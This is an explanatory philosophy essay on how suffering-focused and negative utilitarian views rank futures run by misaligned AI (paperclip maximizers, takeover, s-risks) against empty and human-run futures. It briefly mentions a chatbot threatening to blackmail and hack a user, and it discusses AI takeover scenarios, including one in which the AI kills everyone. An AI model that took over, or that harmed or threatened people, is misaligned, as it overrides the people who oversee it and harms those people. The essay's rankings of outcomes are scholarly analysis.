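# Suffering-focused verdicts on universes run by misaligned AI

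## The futures being compared and the terms needed

Suffering-focused moral views prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. On mild versions, suffering weighs more than happiness, so it takes a larger amount of happiness to make up for a given amount of suffering. On stricter versions, no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. Under absolute negative utilitarianism, the most extreme version, happiness has no weight and the best outcome is the one with the least suffering. Writers on the long-term future have asked what such views imply about a universe permanently controlled by an artificial intelligence whose goals nobody intended.

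Most discussions treat a universe run by misaligned AI as the loss of nearly everything of value. MacAskill, in *Better Futures* (2025), groups AI takeover with human extinction as futures of roughly zero value. Sotala and Gloor, in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), had already found this assumption in both standard scenarios, one in which the AI kills everyone and one in which some form of humanity survives under an AI with worthless goals.

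A universe of unfeeling machines, valued at zero, is a loss only to someone who expects the alternative to be better than zero. Someone who thinks a human future would contain a great deal of suffering, and that happiness cannot make up for it, may regard the machine universe as neutral or even as an improvement. Its value could also differ from zero if the machines have feelings. An AI that fills galaxies with minds could produce a result far worse than nothing if those minds suffer, or a good one if they are happy.

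MacAskill's example illustrates how much the comparison depends on the value of the future humanity gets if it survives. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe, and that the future it then gets is a tenth as good as the best feasible one. Removing the remaining 20 percent risk gains 20 percent of a tenth, or 2 percent of the value of the best feasible future. If the surviving future is instead mildly bad, at minus a tenth of that value, removing the risk loses 2 percent, and takeover becomes the preferable outcome even though nothing about the AI has changed.

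### Misaligned AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "misaligned" in its ordinary technical sense, for an AI system that tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. One of its examples is an early chatbot that produced a message threatening to blackmail, hack and ruin a user, which nobody had intended. In the debate about the far future, the term has a narrower sense and refers to an AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and ends up controlling what happens from then on.

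The standard example of a misaligned AI is the paperclip maximizer, which turns all resources into paperclips. The LessWrong wiki entry *Paperclip maximizer* traces the idea to around 2003 and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a failure in which people give the AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to a human, though the example can also be read as a story about people giving a machine a foolish order. In his essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued that any future without a detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth".

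The example of a paperclip maximizer specifies the machine's goal but not whether anything in its universe can feel. The machine might do all its work with unfeeling equipment, or it might run suffering subroutines, which are processes that suffer while doing a job for a larger system.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik argues that almost any goal gives a sufficiently advanced AI a reason to colonize space, if only to build supercomputers and learn more. He expects colonization to increase suffering, so he cares more about preventing an AI that would spread through space than about preventing an extinction that would leave space empty. Any comparison therefore needs separate entries for an empty universe and a universe run by AI, even if they turn out to score the same.

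### Feeling, and where zero lies

Sentience here means having valenced experience, which is experience that feels good or bad to the one who has it. Valence is how good or bad the experience feels, and pain, pleasure and most emotions have it. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) uses the word "sentience" this way. The philosopher David Chalmers has imagined beings called Vulcans, who are conscious but not sentient in this sense because their experience is completely neutral. McClelland adopts sentientism, the position on which a Vulcan has no interests that anyone could harm or serve. On this view, a universe of paperclip factories would be no better or worse than a universe of Vulcans, since neither contains any welfare.

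Sentientism has critics, as McClelland grants. Some philosophers think that conscious beings without valence still deserve moral consideration, and others think that moral standing has little to do with consciousness. Philosophers also disagree deeply about whether a machine could be conscious. Biological naturalists doubt it because they regard consciousness as a biological phenomenon, while computational functionalists take the possibility seriously because they think the material does not matter. If the naturalists are right, an AI could still fill a universe with suffering, but only by using living bodies.

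All the views discussed below measure the value of an outcome by the welfare of feeling beings. This standard is narrower than the one in *Value is Fragile*, where Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values except a dislike of repetition, and so replays one highly optimized experience until the end of time. He considers that future a failure, but a view that counts only welfare could rate it very good. The forum post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues from a utilitarian standpoint that if AIs are conscious, or on some versions if they merely have preferences, it matters little in itself whether those preferences resemble human ones. The views discussed below give no weight to unfelt preferences, so on these views a paperclip maximizer that feels nothing gains nothing from its paperclips.

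The zero on a welfare scale is the neutral point, the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one living it. *Better than nothing* (Brown, 2023) examines several ways to define this point. The most convenient here starts from an "empty" life, such as that of someone permanently in a coma who feels neither pleasure nor pain. Brown writes a life as a pair of numbers, units of pleasure first and units of pain second, so the empty life is (0, 0). A life is good if it is better than the empty life and bad if it is worse.

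Finding the neutral point for actual people is much harder than defining it. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight survey estimates on a scale from 0 to 10, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. Much of the spread comes from the wording, because people give higher numbers when asked where satisfaction balances dissatisfaction than when asked at what point life stops being worth living. Thirty more years at a level of 7 are worth 60 units if neutral is 5, but 150 units if neutral is 2. Lives at a level of 4 are good if neutral is 2 and bad if neutral is 5, so two observers could agree on every fact about a future full of such lives and still disagree about whether it was a happy one.

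### Five futures

Brown's notation for single lives can also describe whole universes. The numbers for the five futures in the table are invented and are not forecasts. They give total happiness and suffering over all time, in made-up units.

| Future | What it contains | (happiness, suffering) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty cosmos | No minds and no machines | (0, 0) |
| Non-sentient AI cosmos | AI everywhere, and nothing that feels | (0, 0) |
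| Grim AI cosmos | AI and many feeling minds, most of them miserable | (200, 300) |
| Content AI cosmos | AI and just as many feeling minds, nearly all of them happy | (495, 5) |
| Human-run future | A larger population, nearly all of it happy, under human values | (1,000, 10) |

The grim and the content AI cosmos both hold 500 units of experience and differ only in valence, so any gap between their scores comes entirely from how the minds feel. In both the content AI cosmos and the human-run future, suffering makes up about 1 percent of experience, but the human-run future is roughly twice the size, with twice the happiness and twice the suffering. Which of these two is better depends largely on whether doubling a mostly happy world is an improvement.

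Population ethics often reduces a world to one number. In the total view, as the textbook chapter *Population ethics* describes it, that number is the number of people multiplied by their average well-being, so two worlds that both come to 1,000 are equally good. Suffering-focused views also need to know how much suffering a total includes. If we write a future as (happiness, suffering) and count the two equally, (1,000, 10) and (990, 0) both come to 990, but only the first contains any suffering. Keeping both numbers lets us apply each moral view's rule to the same facts. In Brown's example of how much the rule can matter, pain counts double, so a life of (12, 8) scores −4 and is worse than a life of (1, 2), which scores −3, even though the first contains more pleasure than pain.

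The pairs also depend on happiness and suffering having comparable units, an assumption Brown is wary of. Saying that some pleasure is more good than some pain is bad can sound like saying that a brick is more hard than a pillow is soft. Absolute negative utilitarianism avoids this problem because it never weighs happiness against suffering, but the problem applies to every view on which happiness can outweigh suffering.

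Two further simplifications matter more. The first is that each life is wholly happy or wholly miserable, so the 10 units of suffering in the human-run future all belong to people whose lives contain nothing good. Real lives mix happiness and suffering, and some views imply a different verdict when the comparison includes mixed lives.

The numbers also leave out the deaths that a takeover would cause. More than eight billion people are alive now, and an AI that seized control might kill all of them. Almost everyone regards that as a moral horror, including most people who think an empty world would be better than ours. The table covers only the resulting universe, and someone can prefer that universe while being horrified by how it came about.

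### S-risks

The term for the worst futures is s-risk, or suffering risk, which Sotala and Gloor define as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses a looser definition, suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", and sorts the risks by cause into by-products of large projects, deliberate harm, and suffering that arises in nature with no agent involved. If an AI created miserable workers because they were efficient, their suffering would be a by-product.

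Sotala and Gloor distinguish three types of outcome, using a simplified calculus that counts a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1 and never existing as 0.

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of the population at some point in time suffers hellishly, and the population is so large that this fraction outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a net suffering outcome, lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber mostly happy lives at some point in time.
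- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, they outnumber them across everyone who will ever live.

If each unit in the table stands for the same number of lives, the grim AI cosmos is a pan-generational net suffering outcome, with three miserable lives for every two happy ones. The content AI cosmos and the human-run future are not such outcomes, though either might pass through an era when most lives are miserable.

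For the astronomical type, by contrast, the proportion of happy lives doesn't matter. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually colonize tens of millions of galaxies. At that scale, the 1 percent in the human-run future would be an enormous number of lives, and if their suffering were severe enough, this mostly wonderful future would be an s-risk. The same is true of the content AI cosmos. Of the five futures, only the two that score (0, 0) fall outside the definition whatever scale is chosen. Calling a future an s-risk therefore does not settle whether it is bad on balance. A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, might accept an s-risk in exchange for a much larger amount of happiness.

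### Value, likelihood and permission

How good an outcome is, how likely it is, and what anyone may do about it are three separate questions. Sotala and Gloor make a similar distinction. For s-risks to merit work, they require that the outcome be severe enough and reasonably probable, and that there be some way to reduce its severity or probability. The table covers only how good each outcome is.

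It is easy to underrate the difference between how good an outcome is and how likely it is. Someone who cares only about minimizing suffering ranks the non-sentient AI cosmos, with 0 units of suffering, above the human-run future, with 10. But nobody can choose the non-sentient cosmos directly. Suppose a takeover had a 90 percent chance of leading there and a 10 percent chance of leading to the grim AI cosmos, with 300 units. The expected suffering would be 30 units, three times that of the human-run future. With these amounts of suffering, a takeover is better in expectation only if the chance of the grim result is below one in thirty. Attempts at alignment can also fail badly, in what the literature calls a near miss, where an AI's goals come close to human values but differ in a way that causes great suffering. A complete comparison would need to include the probability of a near miss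 too.

Whether a future would be better is a separate question from whether anyone may bring it about. MacAskill points out that a person can care about how the long-run future goes without accepting consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends wholly on the value of its outcomes. Someone might judge a silent universe of machines to be better than anything humans will make of it and still hold that nobody may kill or disempower people to bring it about.

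## Negative utilitarianism and the value of a cosmos without feeling

Some negative utilitarians prefer a universe of unfeeling machines to a mostly happy human future because they deny that happiness has any value of its own. Others who share this preference value happiness highly but think it cannot make up for certain kinds of suffering.

### Why suffering might come first

Discussions of negative utilitarianism usually start with a passage in Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. Popper wrote that "human suffering makes a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help", and that there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is doing well anyway. He also denied that one person's pleasure can outweigh another's pain. Toby Ord notes in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* that Popper meant this only as a rule of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating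 the tolerant and resisting tyranny. R. N. Smart coined the name "negative utilitarianism" in 1958 while objecting that the view would favor destroying the world. Popper replied that he had never meant it as a criterion of right action.

Magnus Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) defends the priority of suffering as a general moral view. Vinding asks the reader to imagine walking past a house in which someone is in torturous pain. Helping carries no risk, and it is hard to name anything more important to do that day. He then asks why the distance to the sufferer should matter. He adds that few people would accept a hundred dollars if it meant a stranger would suffer an hour of the worst torture. Yet most people judge someone far more leniently for keeping a hundred dollars that could have prevented such an hour, even though the outcome is the same.

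Vinding applies the same thought to the far future. In a population of 10^32 people, 99.999999 percent could be extremely happy while the remaining 10^24 live in extreme suffering. He doubts that anything could justify creating those lives. His argument allows that happiness, love and meaning are good in themselves, but denies that they justify additional extreme suffering. The example of the tortured neighbor is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the alternative to helping is only getting on with one's day. The example shows that suffering is urgent, but leaves open whether an enormous amount of happiness could compensate for it.

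In *Tranquilism* (2017), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Lukas Gloor takes the more radical position that pleasure has no value for its own sake. He draws on Buddhism and on Epicurus, who described the goal of a happy life as an untroubled soul. On this view, a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if it contains no craving, meaning a consciously felt need to change something about the current experience. Nothing is therefore better than contentment, and an experience gets worse as cravings get stronger. Pleasure is useful because it displaces cravings, but meditation or absorption in a task can do the same, and a tranquilist considers those states just as good as ecstasy.

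Gloor illustrates this with someone lying comfortably in bed at three in the morning who learns that the most intense pleasure of their life is available nearby. They would have to walk for a minute in the cold to reach it, and after two hours they would go back to sleep and forget it. A hedonist, who values pleasure for its own sake, should think that staying in bed means missing a great good. Gloor thinks staying is perfectly fine as long as no craving for the pleasure disturbs their comfort. He grants that a person may have a considered goal of getting as much pleasure as possible, but he sees no error in lacking that goal.

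Under tranquilism, an experience is bad only when something in it needs to change. By extension, nothing is wrong with dreamless sleep or a universe without consciousness. Gloor says that this extension goes beyond the definition of tranquilism, which covers only experiences, but he considers it straightforward. It puts non-consciousness among the best states of affairs, so the non-sentient AI cosmos is flawless by that standard. Gloor limits this verdict because things other than experiences may matter too, such as people's goals. An empty world might be better in one respect than a world of many happy beings and a few suffering ones, but other reasons could override that judgment.

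A tranquilist would probably revise the numbers for the five futures as well. Gloor observes that something almost always bothers us slightly in everyday life, such as a tight shoe, an itch or a longing for better times. Each of these counts as suffering on his theory, so even people who call their lives happy could add a good deal to the human-run future's 10 units of suffering. Estimates of how much they add depend on introspection, and people's introspective reports differ. Gloor acknowledges that people who rarely feel strong cravings may have less sympathy for the theory.

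Tranquilism belongs to a family of theories that Teo Ajantaival (2021), in *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, calls minimalist. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than which, and a minimalist one has the form "the less this, the better", where "this" may be suffering, cravings, frustrated preferences or unmet needs. Ajantaival proposes testing whether someone shares this outlook by asking how good the contents of a sealed box could make it if they had no effects on anything outside. For a minimalist, no amount of bliss inside could make the box better than an empty one.

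Individual lives can still have positive value on such a view because of what they do for others. Ajantaival thinks this explains much of our conviction that lives are worth living, since real lives are never isolated. A whole universe is much closer to being isolated. If nothing outside it needs help, the inhabitants of the human-run future can relieve one another's suffering, but the value of their future as a whole cannot rise above zero.

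Ajantaival also argues against letting happiness offset suffering at all. Many theories that add up happiness and subtract suffering imply the Very Repugnant Conclusion, that a world of very happy people could be worse than one with an even larger number of people in torment, provided the second world also contained a vast crowd whose lives are barely worth living. Minimalists avoid this conclusion because they hold that the crowd adds nothing to the second world's value, but they must also accept that the very happy people add nothing to the value of the first.

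### Three forms and their rankings

Ord sorts negative utilitarianism by how much weight it leaves for happiness.

- Absolute: only suffering counts.
- Lexical: happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however slight.
- Lexical threshold: happiness counts, and there is some amount of suffering that no amount of happiness can outweigh.

The word "lexical" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. In the mild version of negative utilitarianism, which Ord calls the weak form, enough happiness can always make up for suffering.

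The table applies the three stricter forms to the five futures. The absolute column gives scores and the others give ranks. In both threshold columns, happiness and suffering count equally below the threshold. The last column also assumes that torture makes up the same share of suffering in every future that contains any.

| Future | (happiness, suffering) | Absolute | Lexical | Threshold, only mild suffering | Threshold, some torture |
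|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cosmos | (0, 0) | 0 | tied 1st | tied 3rd | tied 1st |
| Non-sentient AI cosmos | (0, 0) | 0 | tied 1st | tied 3rd | tied 1st |
| Grim AI cosmos | (200, 300) | −300 | 5th | 5th | 5th |
| Content AI cosmos | (495, 5) | −5 | 3rd | 2nd | 3rd |
| Human-run future | (1,000, 10) | −10 | 4th | 1st | 4th |

Under the absolute form, both the non-sentient AI cosmos and the content AI cosmos beat the human-run future. The content AI cosmos wins only because the human-run future is twice as large. If the human-run future were cut in half, to (500, 5), the two would tie.

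The lexical form produces the same order, because happiness can only break ties and the one tie among the five is between two futures that contain no happiness. If humanity abolished suffering and reached (1,000, 0), an absolute negative utilitarian would rank that future level with an empty universe, while a lexical one would rank it above all five. The lexical form would also rank a human-run future with exactly 5 units of suffering above the content AI cosmos, because it contains more happiness, but would rank it below at 5.001 units. Two futures on this scale will hardly ever contain exactly the same amount of suffering, so in practice the two forms differ mainly over futures with no suffering in them.

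With a threshold, the verdict depends on what the 10 units of suffering consist of. If they are all mild pain, the human-run future scores 990 and ranks first. If some are torture, it ranks below the empty cosmos, however much happiness is added. The same rule applies to the content AI cosmos, which scores 490 if its 5 units are all mild pain. A human-run future with 10 units of mild pain would therefore rank above a content AI cosmos whose 5 units included torture, even though the human-run future contains twice as much suffering.

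Most defenders of a threshold have the severity of suffering in mind, though Ord's phrase "some amount of suffering" could also refer to a total that many small pains add up to. A large enough future would cross that kind of threshold by size alone. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Clarifying lexical thresholds* describes a version that sets the threshold where suffering becomes so intense that the sufferer cannot consent to it. Headaches would not cross that threshold, however many people had them.

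### Whether machines could improve on emptiness

The empty cosmos and the non-sentient AI cosmos rank equally because neither contains anything that feels. Human extinction alone would not produce an empty cosmos, since animals would go on living on Earth. Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, finds it disturbingly plausible that most sentient animals have lives not worth living. A cod may produce a million or more young, almost none of which survive to reproduce. An AI that broke up planets for raw material would kill the animals on Earth and prevent any sentient life that might have evolved elsewhere, and a strict minimizer of suffering would have to count this in the AI's favor.

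Gloor doubts that there is much suffering elsewhere to prevent, because the observable universe appears to be empty. He also thinks that only a civilization guided by compassionate values would set out to prevent it. A paperclip maximizer would prevent it only by accident, on planets in its path. As it expanded, it might also meet another civilization and fight it or try to extort something from it, and either could cause suffering on a huge scale. The maximizer's own machinery might feel something too. Even if the probability is small, the expected suffering across galaxies could easily exceed that of the animals on one planet. For someone who cares only about suffering, an empty universe therefore looks safer than one colonized by a paperclip maximizer.

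### Ord's objections

Ord calls the absolute form devastatingly callous. He imagines a utopia full of love and joy, with no suffering, that is about to lose almost all its happiness. Its people will have only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes, an image he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An absolute negative utilitarian who could prevent the loss would have no reason to do so, since (1,000, 0) and (1, 0), in the table's notation, both score zero.

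Gloor has a reply to a very similar case. Most people who compare a meal of pizza with a meal of potatoes from outside prefer the pizza, but someone absorbed in eating the potatoes lacks nothing at that moment. An absolute negative utilitarian objects to the change in the fallen utopia if its people miss their former joys, because they then suffer. If they miss nothing, no one in that world has a complaint. The reply is consistent, but it will persuade only those who already think the view from inside the moment is what counts. Others will say that these people have lost something enormous whether or not they notice.

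The lexical form avoids that objection but faces another. Suppose one of the happy utopians pricks a thumb on a rose thorn, but the pleasure of smelling the rose outweighs the pain. A lexical negative utilitarian would have to reduce everyone to a life of muzak and potatoes if that were the only way to prevent the pinprick. The same rule ranks a human-run future with 1,000 units of happiness and 0.0001 units of suffering below an empty universe. Ord expects most people who see this to adopt a threshold version instead.

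His main objection applies to all the forms. People constantly accept some suffering for something they value more, as when they sprint for a bus to get to the theater on time or go to the gym. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. An absolute or lexical negative utilitarian would have to prevent the trade, which would leave everyone worse off. The table doesn't show this problem because it leaves out mixed lives. If the human-run future spread its 10 units of suffering thinly over otherwise wonderful lives, an absolute negative utilitarian would still prefer the silent machines, even though every inhabitant might be glad to be alive.

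Minimalists answer by questioning what makes a life go well. *Minimalist views of wellbeing* describes a "rollercoaster life" that contains long stretches of unbearable agony along with many pleasures. If goods can offset bads within a life, then with enough pleasures this life is better than a completely untroubled one, which many people will hesitate to accept. The example is a stronger objection to trading agony for pleasure than to accepting minor discomfort, such as running for the bus, so it fits a threshold view better than an absolute one. Gloor offers another response, in which a person's considered goals can matter in addition to how their experiences feel. This would allow people to make such trades.

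Ord also tries to explain away the intuition that Popper appealed to. Popper compared relieving someone's pain with adding happiness to someone already doing well, so he varied both the kind of benefit and who receives it. To separate the two, Ord asks whether we would rather spare an extremely fortunate person a minor pain or give some happiness to a wretched one. Anyone who chooses the second, or even hesitates, is moved at least partly by concern for the worst off. A theory that gives priority to the worst off can still treat happiness as good.

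Critics have called other parts of Ord's essay unfair. Ord writes that to his knowledge no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016), in *Thoughts on Ord's "Why I'm not a negative utilitarian"*, cites several who have defended it or a similar view, and objects that Ord makes strong claims without caveats. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* adds that the essay misleads readers about Popper. These complaints concern the view's reputation more than its merits, and having distinguished supporters would not make the pinprick and bus examples any less awkward for it.

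### From a pinprick to torture in small steps

Under the threshold form, happiness can outweigh a pinprick but never torture, so the view must draw a line somewhere between the two. Ord argues against such a line using a long series of pains that runs from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If no pain in the series is infinitely worse than its neighbor, a million people in agony are only finitely many times as bad as a million people with pinpricks. A million pinpricks are only finitely many times as bad as one, and some amount of happiness, say one happy year, outweighs a single pinprick. So if happiness can keep adding up, some amount of it must outweigh a million people in agony.

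A defender can escape only by accepting a sudden break at some point. One pain might be infinitely worse than another that feels almost the same, one more pinprick might make things infinitely worse, or the value of extra happiness might have a limit. Ord finds all of these very unintuitive, but he concedes that they are not as bad as the implications of the absolute and lexical forms.

Someone could accept Ord's whole argument and still rank every attainable human future below an empty universe. To use invented numbers, suppose the series has a hundred steps and each pain is ten times as bad as the next. One agony is then as bad as 10^100 pinpricks. Vinding cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that the accessible universe could sustain 10^60 human life-years, counting emulated minds. If each happy year outweighs only one pinprick, 10^60 happy years could not outweigh a single agony.

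Vinding (2022), in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, collects several ways of resisting the argument. He first points to a break that most hedonists already accept, since they hold that no number of perfectly neutral experiences is as bad as one slightly unpleasant one. The unpleasantness can be tiny and still differ in kind from neutrality. Genuine pain might likewise begin as a small step along a dimension that discomfort lacks. In a toy model, one neural circuit produces discomfort and another produces pain, and the break comes when the second circuit first becomes active.

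Another option is to count each additional mild pain less than the one before. If the first adds 1 unit of badness, the second a half, the third a quarter, and so on, the total never reaches 2, so a torture with 3 units of badness remains worse than any number of mild pains. This looks arbitrary, since the last person to get a headache suffers as much as the first. Vinding suggests that the discount might apply only when we compare pains of different intensities.

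The option he prefers gives up the demand for yes-or-no answers. Someone might hold, to a degree of 0.01, that a given pain is worse than any number of slightly milder pains. If these degrees add up along the series, the claim holds to a degree of 0.1 for pains ten steps apart and to a degree of 1 for pains a hundred steps apart. Torture is then worse than any amount of discomfort, although no single step contains a sharp break. The arithmetic works, but it is harder to say what a degree of 0.01 means for a choice between two outcomes.

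The two sides also disagree about which intuitions to trust. Ord distrusts his own when the numbers are large, because a million sufferers and a billion sufferers feel much the same to him. Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, contrasts this scope neglect with a neglect of intensity. He has written that when he was a classical utilitarian, he gave almost no thought to how bad suffering can get.

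### Mogensen's argument for a threshold

Mogensen derives a threshold view from five premises about which populations are better than others, without relying on any intuition about torture and happiness. He considers each premise plausible on its face.

- **Completeness:** of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
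- **Separability:** people whom a choice leaves unaffected make no difference to which option is better.
- **No trade from torture to mild misery:** some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living.
- **Good lives are always outweighable:** however many good lives we add to a population, adding enough bad lives along with them makes things worse, even if the bad lives are only mildly bad.

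The proof has two stages. The first shows that one tortured life is worse than any number of mildly bad lives. Suppose instead that it were no worse than some number of them, say a thousand. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would then be no worse than two thousand mildly bad ones, ten would be no worse than ten thousand, and so on for any number of tortured lives, which contradicts the fourth premise. The second stage adds blissful lives to a population. By the fifth premise, for any number of blissful lives, there is some number of mildly bad lives such that adding both makes the population worse. Replacing those mildly bad lives with one tortured life makes it worse still. So adding one tortured life makes the population worse, however many blissful lives are added with it.

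This conclusion implies that the human-run future and the content AI cosmos are each worse than the empty cosmos if they contain even one tortured life. But Mogensen measures whole lives, so a person who is tortured and then has many good decades need not count as having a tortured life.

Mogensen does not claim we should accept the conclusion, and he doubts that it has much intuitive support of its own. Sotala and Gloor find the underlying intuition in Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child. Mogensen thinks readers sympathize with those who leave because the city wrongs the child and they don't want to be complicit. When he imagines a child in a far-off country whose misery does nothing to sustain the city, he no longer feels that the child's suffering outweighs everything good in Omelas.

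Mogensen thinks the biggest drawback of accepting the conclusion is that it appears to make human extinction desirable. A defender can set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever live a life below it, or can point out that a ranking of populations does not tell anyone what to do. Giving up completeness helps little, because it leaves a weaker version of the conclusion, in which some fixed number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness. If that number is ten billion and the future holds 10^28 people, a figure Mogensen cites as a conservative estimate, the chance of a tortured life would have to be below one in 10^18 per person to keep the expected number under the limit. Giving up separability would make the value of our choices depend on people we cannot affect, including the ancient Egyptians. Mogensen cannot take seriously giving up transitivity.

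That leaves the fourth and fifth premises. The natural alternative to the fourth is to accept that ten billion lives of unrelieved agony could be better than a large enough number of lives that are almost worth living. Many people find that repugnant, though some specialists don't. Rejecting the fifth means holding that some lives are so good that adding them makes up for any number of barely bad ones. This is possible if welfare has two components, one for what is deep and important in a life and one for everything trivial, and the trivial component decides only when the important one is equal. Barely bad lives then differ from neutral ones only in the trivial component, so no number of them can outweigh a gain in the important one. Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* develops a more refined theory along these lines.

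Mogensen thinks the fifth premise may also decide whether the world today is good on balance. If it is true, the brief and possibly bad lives of countless fish and chickens could outweigh everything good in human lives. If it is false, an optimist can reply that such lives are at worst barely bad and that the best human lives outrank any number of them. Rejecting the premise also blocks the proof of a threshold, but it does not show that happiness can outweigh torture, because the torture in a human-run future would also belong to the important component, and something in that component would still have to outweigh it.

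## Asymmetry views on happy and miserable lives

Asymmetry views give happiness more weight than absolute negative utilitarianism does. On these views, the happiness of existing people counts fully, but we have no comparable reason to create new people so that they can be happy. Jan Narveson first discussed the idea in 1967, and later wrote that we favor making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Jeff McMahan named it the asymmetry in 1981 and has since argued against it. Roberts (2025) replies in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* that McMahan's two most compelling arguments fall short.

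Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, distinguishes two versions of the asymmetry. In the first, which is about reasons, we have a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would not be worth living, but no reason to create someone just because their life would be worth living. In the second, which is about outcomes, a new miserable life makes the world worse, but a new happy life does not make it better. Scoring whole futures requires the second version. Frick thinks it is true because the first is true.

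Ordinary judgments often fit the asymmetry. Frick takes an example from John Broome, a philosopher who argued against the idea for almost fifteen years but still found it intuitive. When safer roads save lives, the people saved go on to have descendants, whose total well-being will usually be far greater than their own. Yet people who assess road safety routinely ignore those descendants.

Defenders usually explain the asymmetry in terms of complaints. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) describes someone we knowingly create with a bad life as our victim, who has a complaint about what we did. If we don't create someone who would have been happy, there is no victim to complain. But a happy person could also be glad that we created them, and this explanation doesn't show why the complaint should count when the gladness does not. David Benatar, Christoph Fehige and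 Johann Frick each try to explain this difference.

### Absent pleasures and satisfied preferences

Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) compares living a life with never existing. The argument has four steps.

1. Any pain in a life makes it worse in one respect than never existing, because the absence of pain is good even when nobody exists to enjoy it.
2. No pleasure in a life makes it better in any respect than never existing, because the absence of pleasure is not bad when nobody exists to miss it.
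3. Every life contains some pain.
4. So every life is worse, for the person who lives it, than never existing.

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, tests Benatar's argument on a man named Csaba, who has pure bliss worth 5 units in the first half of his life and only mild suffering worth −1 in the second. Benatar counts the suffering against Csaba's life but does not count the bliss in its favor, so he must conclude that Csaba would have been better off never existing. Benatar also says that we should be indifferent between never existing and a life that contains pleasure and no pain. Csaba might have had such a life, with a mild buzz of pleasure worth 1 unit in each half. Most people would think the life with 5 and −1 better for him. If it is better than a life that is no worse than never existing, it cannot be worse than never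 existing. Benatar could avoid this contradiction only by denying that pain at one time is ever worth accepting for greater happiness at another. That would make it a mistake, in Ord's example, to endure the discomfort of running for a bus to get to the theater.

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) reaches a similar position from preferences. He assumes that a world's value depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. He then argues that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference at all, a doctrine he calls antifrustrationism. If a frustrated preference is worse than either, adding a person whose preferences are all satisfied leaves the world as good as it was, and adding a person with any frustrated preference makes it worse. The theory fits thirst well, since someone who takes a pill that causes thirst and then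 drinks a glass of water seems to have gained nothing. It fits some other desires less well. A person who comes to love music and then hears a great deal of it does seem to have gained something.

Both theories are more extreme than Narveson's slogan. Sotala and Gloor observe that under these theories a new life is at best neutral, and only if it contains no suffering or frustrated preferences. Every realistic life then counts as a loss, even one that the person living it considers wonderful.

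### Reasons that depend on someone existing

Frick wants to preserve the view that creating ordinary good lives is neutral. He first rejects several attempts to do so by limiting whose well-being counts. If only people alive now count, we have no reason to avoid creating a miserable child. If only people who will actually exist count, we can face a choice with no right answer. Suppose we must create either a person who will live in agony for 25 years or a different person who will live in agony for 50. Only the interests of the person we create count, so whichever we choose, our choice is wrong and the alternative would have been right.

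Such views also face what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a woman can have a moderately happy child or, by conceiving at a different time, a different child who will be very happy. Neither option is worse for her. Almost everyone thinks she has strong reason to have the happier child. But if she has the moderately happy child, that child could not complain, since the child's only alternative was never to exist.

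Instead of asking whose well-being matters, Frick asks how it matters. His argument against any reason to create happy people runs as follows.

1. People's well-being matters only because the people themselves matter.
2. A person matters because of properties that the person has, such as being able to choose their own ends.
3. Someone who never exists has no properties.
4. So it is of no moral concern that someone who never exists isn't happy.
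5. If we had a reason to create people because they would be happy, failing to create them would be a matter of moral concern. So we have no such reason.

Frick compares creating people with making promises. We have a reason not to make a promise that we will be unable to keep, but no reason to make one just because we could keep it. Similarly, he thinks we have a reason to ensure that *if* we create a person, that person's life is at least worth living. If a child's life would unavoidably be miserable, we can ensure this only by not creating the child, so we have a reason not to. If the child's life would be good, we meet the condition whether or not we create the child, so this reason doesn't count for or against doing so.

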